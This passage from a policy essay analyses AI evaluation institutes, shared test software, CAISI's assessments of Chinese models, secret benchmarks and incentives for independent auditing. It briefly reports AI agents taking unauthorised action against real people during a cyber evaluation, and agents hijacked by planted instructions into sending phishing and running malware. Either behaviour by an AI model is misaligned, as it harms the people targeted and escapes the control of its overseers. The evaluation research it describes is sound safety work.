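Test software fits the best-shot rule better, and its main supplier is a country that doesn't lead in AI. UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, to the public in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three parts, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*:

- **A dataset** contains the questions, with correct answers or instructions for grading.
- **Solvers** are the steps that produce a response. The simplest one just puts the question to the model. Others make the model criticise its own draft or let it work as an agent with software tools.
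- **A scorer** grades the response, for example by comparing text or asking another model to judge.

The documentation uses the Sally-Anne test from psychology, which measures whether someone can work out another person's false beliefs. Each question is a short story about people who move objects, and the model may have to say where a character will look for an object. An evaluator can run the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral by changing the model's name in the command.

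UK AISI reported that by November 2024 more than 50 people, including staff of other safety institutes and leading developers, had contributed to Inspect. Its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* puts the number at over 240 by June 2026 and says that other government institutions use the software. METR built its own evaluation platform on Inspect. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent to test DeepSeek V4, so the American government relies on British software for some of its evaluations.

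Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that a common tool avoids duplicated work and makes tests easier to share. Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used other software. But by switching, Apollo would have less control over the design, might wait longer for new features and could need weeks to convert its existing tests. Quick replies from Inspect's British team helped to persuade Apollo, which suggests that a provider of shared software has to keep supporting its users after the release.

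To test models well, a ministry needs not only software but also computing power, a secure place to run untrusted code and a way to track what its researchers ask of each model. UK AISI published its methods for meeting these needs in June 2026, along with some of the code. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* describes the collection of over 200 ready-made tests that accompanies Inspect, which the London nonprofit now maintains. It accepts code only from approved contributors, though anyone can report a fault. J.J. Allaire created Inspect and also founded Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri from Anthropic, so he has had a large role in two widely used tools.

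The provider of a best-shot good only has to be best at that particular task. Britain could supply Inspect because the work depended more on good engineers than on the most advanced models.

### Which institutes write tests and which use them

From the start, governments expected to divide the work roughly this way. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues placed the British and American institutes "upstream", where they would develop tests, and Japan's "downstream". Japan planned to use other institutes' research and evaluations, and had announced that its own institute would do no research and development. Araujo and colleagues thought the EU and Canada might do the same, given their money, staff and access to companies. Only Britain had by then published significant work on specific evaluations. The US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

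The division is less clear now. Japan helped lead the International Network's joint test of AI agents, and the EU has arranged to buy biology tests from SecureBio. Britain still covers the widest range. AISI has published work on cyberattacks, biology, persuasion and the monitoring of AI agents, and in May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute. The American centre focuses more on national needs. Under the Action Plan it evaluates Chinese frontier models, and NIST says the centre must also assess the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. Other countries can use its published results, but American priorities determine which models it examines.

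### Running tests on each model

A test set can serve many models, but somebody has to run it again for each new one. The results are easy to share, so one competent tester per model might be enough. The provider's costs depend on how many models appear, and hardly at all on how many governments read the results. At the rate the Atlantic Council commission counted, the provider would test about 27 frontier models a year.

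Any tester with enough chips can evaluate an open-weight model, as CAISI did when it ran DeepSeek V4 on rented cloud hardware. To evaluate a closed model, even the best tester also needs access to the model.

Two competent testers can also get different scores from the same questions. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, surrounding software and limits on how much text the model may process. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability.

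Some safety tests are themselves dangerous to run. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Containment is a weakest-link good, since one careless tester can release an agent that all the others would have contained. This is a reason to run the most dangerous tests in a few secure places, even if many countries write their own tests.

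### Safeguards and adoption

Research on safeguards can serve everyone. For example, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models works, but further training may undo the protection. Other developers can use this finding without repeating the experiment. But each still has to apply the safeguard to its own models, and no outside provider can do that for a company that refuses.

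When the danger is deliberate misuse, safeguards nearly follow the weakest-link rule, because the attacker chooses the model. NIST reports that, in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. An attacker refused by a stricter model can switch to Kimi K3, though it is less capable than the leading American models. AISI estimates that two other recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, match closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Good safeguards on the leading models therefore delay attackers, but probably by months rather than years.

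Accidents follow a milder rule. In another invented example, five developers each have a 2% chance of a severe failure in a given year if they don't test their models, and a 0.4% chance if they do. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is:

| Developers that test | Calculation | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 − 0.996⁵ | About 2.0% |
| Four | 1 − 0.996⁴ × 0.98 | About 3.6% |
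| None | 1 − 0.98⁵ | About 9.6% |

In the middle row, the one developer that doesn't test accounts for more than half of the risk, but testing by the other four still achieves about four-fifths of the possible reduction. A provider can greatly reduce the risk of accidents by persuading most developers to use its tests, but a single unprotected model can undo much of the work against misuse.

Independence means that a failure at one company does not change the chance of a failure at another. Real developers use similar training methods and copy one another's safeguards, so their failures may well have common causes. If all five always failed in the same circumstances, the chance of at least one failure would be only 0.4% when all of them test and 2% when none does. The average number of failures would be the same as under independence, but all five would fail together, which could be far worse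 than a single failure.

A common test can create this kind of link. If all five developers pass the same test and it misses the danger completely, each still has a 2% chance of failure. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails is 9.6%, but everyone believes it is 2.0%.

### Thresholds and errors in a common test

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows that even a carefully made test can contain many errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it with expert mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

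After FrontierMath was corrected, models ranked in much the same order but scored higher across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Many of the errors had presumably caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the hardest problems before the correction and 72.5% after it. The figures come from different sources and have wide margins of error, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

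FrontierMath tests mathematics, but the same kind of error in a safety test would matter a great deal for a risk threshold, the level of measured danger at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. A buyer who only wants the better of two models can still use a test that marks every model down, but a regulator needs an accurate score to apply a threshold. If a biology test had a threshold of 50% and the same errors as FrontierMath, a model that deserved 72.5% could score 35% and pass as safe, and every country that used the test would make the same mistake.

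One provider can supply a threat model, draft a risk threshold and show what evidence supports it, but it can't decide for other countries how much risk they should accept. A country with weak hospitals may reasonably want a lower threshold for biological risks than one that can contain an outbreak. If developers can choose where to release a model, the most lenient threshold matters most because they can release the model in the country that sets it.

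On 11 May, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review of its own test had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version a month later. One advantage of a single well-maintained test is that everyone who uses it gets the same correction at the same time, as FrontierMath's users did. But a government that had already cleared a model on such a test would itself have to reopen that decision.

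## Who pays, who controls, and whether others can trust the results

A government that relies on a test it did not run has to judge whether the tester had a reason to prefer a particular result. The best evidence on this for a state provider comes from CAISSI, because its mandate is public and it has assessed its main rival's models in detail. It published the assessments described here under its previous name, CAISI.

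### What CAISSI costs and who can change it

Published figures for the centre's budget range from $10 million to $55 million a year, mostly because some writers confuse it with NIST's wider AI programme. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending bill, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's research and measurement work on AI, and allowed "up to" $10 million for expanding that work through the centre. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a commercial blog post from Granted AI, attributes the entire $55 million to the centre, then gives $10 million as the amount for its operations.

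NIST (2026) puts the centre's current funding at $11.0 million in budget slides from June. IFP's estimate of about $15 million is higher than either official figure, so $10 million to $11 million seems the safer range. The 2027 budget request would raise funding to $28.0 million. That is just above the $26 million IFP considers the minimum, but a third of what it thinks a properly equipped centre needs. The request would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so the administration values this part of the agency more than most. The stated purposes of the increase include wider adoption of American AI abroad and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

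The British government gave the taskforce that became UK AISI an initial £100 million in 2023, whereas the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff in October 2024. The British sum was start-up funding for more than one year, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The American centre has since lost some staff, but it can draw on other agencies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health work with it on national security testing. This gives the centre access to rare knowledge but makes it dependent on agencies with their own aims.

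Congress funds the centre, but the Commerce Department created it on President Biden's instructions (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), and Secretary Lutnick later re-established it under a new name. Neither step needed a vote in Congress. The administration also controls who leads the centre. In April 2026 it dropped its plan to make a former Anthropic researcher director, and by May Chris Fall held the post. UK AISI is also part of a government department, so its ministers have similar power over it.

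### A tester that also promotes American AI

CAISI's mandate gives it two jobs that can conflict. It has to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses in models, which may hurt the companies that make them. It must also help secure American dominance of international standards and resist foreign rules that burden American technology. The Commerce Department used almost the same wording when it announced CAISI in June 2025, so these goals were there from the start.

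The mandate also treats American and foreign models differently. NIST asks the centre to assess the capabilities of both, but mentions backdoors, hidden malicious behaviour and "malign foreign influence" only in relation to adversaries' systems. A ministry in Brazil or Indonesia would want to know about hidden influence in any imported model, including an American one, but CAISI has no instruction to check American models for it.

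CAISI's access depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They build on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Government staff can examine models before release and test them again afterwards. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails.

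All these agreements are voluntary, so a company may be less willing to cooperate again with a tester that embarrasses it. CAISI is also supposed to be the industry's main contact in government. This doesn't prove that it is lenient with American developers, but outsiders can't easily check because it publishes so little about them.

### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards, including some of unreleased models. Only a few had been published. The centre, under its original name, and UK AISI published joint assessments of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. As CAISI, it published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

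There are detailed American reports on Chinese models, which anyone can download and test, but hardly any on the American models that few outsiders could examine before release. Commercial confidentiality probably explains part of this difference. The Action Plan explains another part, because it directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and did not require the same for American ones.

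Even this limited publication seemed at risk in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports but continue internal testing while the government carried out its new executive order. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

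In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also praised CAISI for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". Even one of the centre's defenders valued its reports partly for their use in commercial competition with China.

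The pause was either short or incomplete. NIST released an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint work with UK AISI on Kimi K3 came out the same month. Both models are Chinese. The reported order is still a problem for foreign users, because it suggests that political officials can decide when the world hears about a danger. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that the administration's contradictory impulses and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI.

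### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

CAISI's September 2025 study compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, while CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the main findings were:

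- **Capability.** The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. On software engineering and cyber tasks it solved over 20% more.
- **Cost.** One American model did similar work for 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks. It was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).
- **Hijacking.** Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
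- **Jailbreaks.** With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models.
- **Political content.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's numbers are less one-sided. CAISI later reported scores on eight benchmarks in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, and three of the columns are enough to show this.

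| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

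DeepSeek scored far below GPT-5 on the cyber tests but less than a point below it on MMLU-Pro. It also beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the study, on six of the eight benchmarks, though gpt-oss is a much smaller model. Someone who wanted a model to run on their own computers could have concluded nearly the opposite of what Lutnick did.

Eric Hartford, who develops open models, attacked CAISI's study of DeepSeek as a political "hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he says that CAISI left out other open models, that outsiders cannot reproduce its private benchmarks, and that a test for Chinese bias needs a matching test for American bias. He also objects that the study does not clearly distinguish between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded model on a private machine, which does not.

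Hartford is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open model. The study included gpt-oss, though not Meta's Llama or Mistral's models. His point about political bias is stronger. CAISI asked the models it tested 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to i-HLS, which also reports that NIST called the results preliminary. The study had no similar set of questions on, say, American foreign policy. Hartford has an interest of his own, because he makes models with the safeguards removed.

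Outside testing supports the jailbreak finding but also Hartford's explanation of it. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that DeepSeek R1 had let through all 50 harmful prompts they tried, while Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, had let through 96%.

The later study of Kimi K2 Thinking treats political content more carefully by separating the results by language. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the party talking points in CAISI's test, about the same as DeepSeek R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and a minimal share in Spanish and Arabic. The Spanish results matter most for a Mexican ministry, which would have been misled by a headline about Chinese censorship.

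### GLM-5.2 and the later assessments

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is better than the publicity for the DeepSeek study would suggest. According to the assessment, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. It performed as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old, and matched Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities.

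CAISI took steps to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It ran the model on its own servers with the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt written by Z.ai. Without that prompt, the scores would have been 5–10% lower.

The safeguards results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. However, none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and it resisted automated attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

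The main weakness of CAISI's comparison is that, in the safeguards tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters but ran GLM-5.2 without any. It did this because someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filters. That is a sensible way to estimate what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but it is a weaker guide to how Z.ai's online service compares with OpenAI's. CAISI warns that tests of the online service might give different results.

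Outside results mostly agree with CAISI about the model's abilities. CAISI's figure of about four months is at the end more favorable to the model of UK AISI's estimate, a four- to seven-month lag on cyber tasks. UK AISI works closely with CAISI, so its estimate is only partly independent. The model was also competitive on particular security tasks in tests by two companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026).

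CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 leaves out cost. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites an estimate by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that GLM-5.2 offered similar abilities to leading American models for as little as a quarter of the price. Buyers would have found cost information useful, and CAISI had included it in its two DeepSeek evaluations. The second found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. So the omission may not have been deliberate, but a fixed list of topics for every evaluation would remove the doubt.

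Readers can learn a good deal from a tester whose bias they know. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all rival models are weak, and that a tester biased against rivals calls all the weak ones weak but also 40% of the strong ones. Out of 100 models, it calls 70 weak, of which 20 are really strong, so an unfavourable verdict is right about 71% of the time. The 30 models it calls strong are all strong, so a favourable verdict is always right. CAISI's findings that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheap and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking therefore deserve more confidence than an unfavourable finding of the same technical quality. For American models, a favourable verdict deserves less confidence than an unfavourable one.

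The numbers in these reports seem fairly reliable. Most of the bias is in which models CAISI writes about and what ministers say about the results. A foreign government can correct for a boastful press release by reading the report, but it has no such remedy if CAISI never published an evaluation.

### Secret test sets

Results from tests that CAISI keeps secret are the hardest to check. On PortBench, its private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher, 91.4% to 90.9%. CAISI considers PortBench better evidence because no developer can have trained a model on its questions. But the two tests measure different skills, so the results may differ simply because GLM-5.2 is better at science than at software engineering. Outsiders can't see PortBench, so they have to accept CAISI's judgement.

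Public tests give some support to CAISI's findings. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, which anyone can inspect, scoring 21.4% against 38.1%. The findings would be more suspect if a Chinese model did badly only on tests that Americans kept secret.

NIST is extending the use of secret data. In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, Kelley (2026) reported on 27 July that a new programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, would grade models in selected areas on data available nowhere else. NIST describes the programme as a "sequestered testbed environment" for researchers. In a sequestered test, the organiser keeps the questions secret, runs each model on them under controlled conditions and releases only the scores, so that the questions stay out of training data.

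The drawback of keeping a test secret is that only the organiser can find its mistakes. A secret government test could contain as many errors as FrontierMath did before its correction, and a company that believed its model had failed unfairly could not point to the faulty question. The organiser could also change the questions after seeing the first results without anyone else knowing.

Some of these problems are easy to address. Before a test begins, the organiser can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file of questions. If anyone later changes a question, the file will no longer produce the same string. When the organiser retires the test and releases the questions, outsiders can use the hash to confirm that they are the original ones, and can look for errors. The organiser can also let a second institute inspect the questions in confidence. This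 may be the only check on tests about the most dangerous subjects, such as pathogens, because their questions may never be safe to release.

### Two encryption standards from the same agency

NIST has faced the question of foreign trust before, in cryptography, and its record there includes a great success and a serious failure.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) succeeded, and it now protects much of the world's internet traffic. Its predecessor, DES, was distrusted for years because IBM had designed it in the 1970s with secret advice from the NSA, and outsiders feared that the agency had weakened it. Later research showed that changes to one part of the design had made it stronger against a kind of attack that was not yet publicly known. But the NSA had not explained those changes, so outsiders distrusted even its honest help.

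In 1997 NIST announced an open competition to replace the Data Encryption Standard. It accepted 15 designs from around the world in 1998 and invited anyone to attack them. Rival teams published weaknesses in one another's designs and debated them at public conferences. NIST narrowed the field to five in 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over entries from American teams at IBM and RSA. NIST published its reasons, and the standard took effect in 2002.

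A foreign government didn't need to trust NIST's motives, because its own mathematicians could study the winner and every losing design. NIST also chose a foreign winner, which showed that it was willing to decide against American companies.

The failure is Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four methods for generating random numbers that NIST standardised in 2006. Encryption relies on such numbers, and anyone who can predict them can read the messages. The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which mathematicians have defined a way to add points together. The generator holds a secret number s. At each step it computes

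s′ = x(s·P),

output = x(s′·Q), with the first 16 bits removed,

where s·P means P added to itself s times and x(…) is a point's horizontal coordinate. The next secret number will be x(s′·P). Now suppose someone knows a number d such that P = d·Q. Then

s′·P = d·(s′·Q).

This person sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to recover the point s′·Q. Multiplying that point by d gives s′·P, which reveals the generator's next secret number and all its later output. Nobody else can feasibly work out d from P and Q, but whoever chose the two points could have chosen d first.

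Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this publicly in 2007. The standard's elliptic-curve points had come from the NSA, and NIST could not show that the agency had chosen them at random. NIST kept the standard anyway. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had written the standard and inserted a back door. NIST then advised against using the standard and removed it from its guidance in 2014. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew d.

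An international standard published through the International Organization for Standardization also included the method, so needing several countries' approval had not kept it out. Outsiders found the weakness within about a year because the method was public, and a secret test would have made that harder. But no one with authority acted on the finding until six years later, after a leak.

An outside panel that reviewed the Dual_EC_DRBG affair for NIST in 2014 advised the agency to build its own expertise so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. CAISI, with its small budget and borrowed experts, is in a similar position today, and the NSA shares responsibility for the government's secret benchmark for frontier models with the Treasury and CISA. American officials have good reason to involve the NSA, which knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone, but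 after Dual_EC_DRBG foreign governments have equally good reason to be wary of its role.

AI testers can copy only part of the AES competition. Everything about a good cipher can be public except the user's key, but test questions soon lose their value once published. NIST could still hold an open competition for the method, scoring rules and software, and keep only the final questions secret. Researchers in many countries could then find faults in the design, but not mistakes in individual questions.

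### When the provider is a developer

A company that supplies tests to its competitors has a more direct conflict of interest than a state does. CAISI doesn't sell models, but a developer loses money if its own model fails a test and may gain customers if a rival's does. A developer can also favour itself without meaning to, because its staff tend to write tests for faults they have already found and fixed.

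FrontierMath, a mathematics test built by Epoch AI, is the best-known example of the conflict. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems, when other models solved about 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the questions and answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

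In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version in December, probably with more computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But customers who relied on OpenAI's figure would have expected too much of the released model, and Epoch's separate test revealed the difference.

The case also shows a problem with secret tests supplied by a company. If Anthropic, for example, wrote a secret test and licensed it to every developer, only Anthropic would know the questions in advance. Its competitors would have to trust that none of the questions had reached Anthropic's training data. A state provider has an advantage here, at least as long as it doesn't build frontier models itself.

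The American government also has a motive to favor American models over Chinese ones, while a developer has a motive to favor its own models over every competitor's. Tests of a leading American model by its developer and by CAISI could therefore both err in the model's favor. A test by a competitor, like those Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models, would be a better check, and so would a test by a country with less at stake. Britain partly fits that description, although DeepMind is in London and the British government has partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services.

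### Separating the payer from the tester

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) offers the most detailed remedy for companies' conflict of interest. It complains that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that developers run themselves or commission from testers they have selected. (CAISSI and UK AISI are exceptions, but voluntary ones.) Under the proposal, Congress would set up a federal clearinghouse that works in four steps:

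1. It accredits private auditors that meet minimum standards.
2. Developers who opt in pay fees to the clearinghouse.
3. The clearinghouse assigns an auditor to each developer.
4. The fees pay for the audits, and government officials oversee the auditors.

The developer still bears the cost, but it no longer chooses the tester, so an auditor can't win more work by being lenient.

Good evidence for this idea comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.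 These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show that random assignment alone would be enough. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal. Repeating a test is harder with an unreleased model than with a chimney, which an inspector can revisit with another instrument. A second auditor of the model needs the developer's permission, a secure place to work and ideally a different set of questions. The clearinghouse would need to pay for the second tests as well as the first.

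Voluntary participation is another weakness. A developer with an embarrassing model could stay out, and the public would learn only that it had not joined. The proposal favors private auditors on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, so it could be open to the same influence, and whoever controlled it would decide which auditors were fit to work. An American customer might reasonably accept this risk, but a foreign government would still be relying on Washington, if only indirectly.

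An equivalent reform for state providers would be to move the promotion of American technology to another office and let CAISI decide when to publish. This would cost almost nothing, but it is unlikely to happen soon because it would go against the administration's stated reason for increasing the budget.

Foreign governments can check more results themselves by repeating the tests. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's public tests, and the report gives most of the settings they would need. Closed models are harder to check this way. In March 2026, according to Edwards, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods work, a foreign institute could run its own private questions on an American model without either side revealing its secrets. The institute would then have a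 second opinion that does not depend on CAISI's questions or its decision to publish.

Shared boards could also help, but membership alone does little. NIST's AI consortium has about 280 member organisations, including companies and universities. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements since it began in 2024. The consortium now has six task groups, including one on testing and one on chemical and biological security, and will admit new members with relevant skills in the order they apply. To earn foreign users' trust, a board would need some power, such as a right to inspect secret questions or to publish a result that the provider wanted to withhold.

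## How states and developers are brought to take part

Even a provider that everyone trusts needs states and companies to cooperate with it. Each of them will weigh what it gains by joining against what joining costs and what it could have instead. Write A for the value of access that only participants get, P for the penalties an actor avoids by joining, C for the cost of complying, D for the cost of disclosing information, and O for the value of its best alternative outside the scheme. The actor joins if

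A + P > C + D + O.

A penalty adds its expected value to P, so a fine of 100 that a regulator imposes on one offender in ten adds only 10. A published test adds nothing to A because outsiders can download it too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country values American chips and models at 100 a year. Joining a scheme that requires American tests would also spare it tariffs worth 10. Complying would cost it 30, and opening its developers' models to the testers 20. A rival supplier offers chips and models without requiring tests.

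| Situation | A + P | C + D + O | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's offer is worth 40 | 110 | 90 | Joins |
| The rival's offer improves to 70 | 110 | 120 | Stays out |
| The offer is still 70, but confidential testing cuts D to 5 | 110 | 105 | Joins |

In the second row, the country changes its decision even though the American terms are the same. The US could respond with more chips or higher tariffs, but the third row shows that a less intrusive test may work just as well. The provider can also lower C by asking for less. Asking for less is the easiest way to collect signatures, so a long list of participants may only mean that joining requires very little.

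### Executive Order 14409

The US government has mostly encouraged its own developers to take part by asking little of them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals with cyber risks. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask for this decision while it is still building the model. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners would normally get the model before the public does, so officials could examine it well before general release. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not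 authorise compulsory licences or advance clearance.

In return, the government promises to protect the developer's secrets and to help choose the trusted partners. A developer may also learn the NSA's assessment of its model, which no private tester could provide, but officials don't have to share it. The help with choosing partners is less valuable because developers can choose them themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had already restricted its Mythos model to a small group of technology companies, banks and other partners, and said on the day of the order that it had added another 150 organisations.

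Disclosure could pose considerable risks to developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that officials may ask probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of earlier attempts to break its safeguards. Federal computers would then hold sensitive details from several companies and become an attractive target for attackers.

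A developer also can't easily predict what taking part will involve, because the threshold is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The government has published no criteria for trusted partners either. The paper proposes letting federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards and having NIST publish the criteria. These centres already work with the security agencies and take no money from developers. Using them would add a step, but companies would better understand what they were agreeing to.

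Industry had already won a shorter testing period. PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump put off signing the earlier 90-day version after objections from companies and investors, including his former AI adviser David Sacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the shorter version. They already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order required little new of them, and their praise is weak evidence that they will hand over models under it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline, if the threshold covers too few models or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers.

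The invitation carries some pressure, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer that declines a voluntary review may expect harsher treatment later, which adds something to P. But a company can't tell how much it adds, because no rule specifies when the government will use such powers. It might even conclude that letting the NSA examine a very capable model would make a suspension more likely.

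### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the one-page text, which commits each company to four layers of oversight. The company first sets up controls to monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

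The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce a common test, but the Accord itself sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and test questions, so clean reports on different companies' models may be hard to compare.

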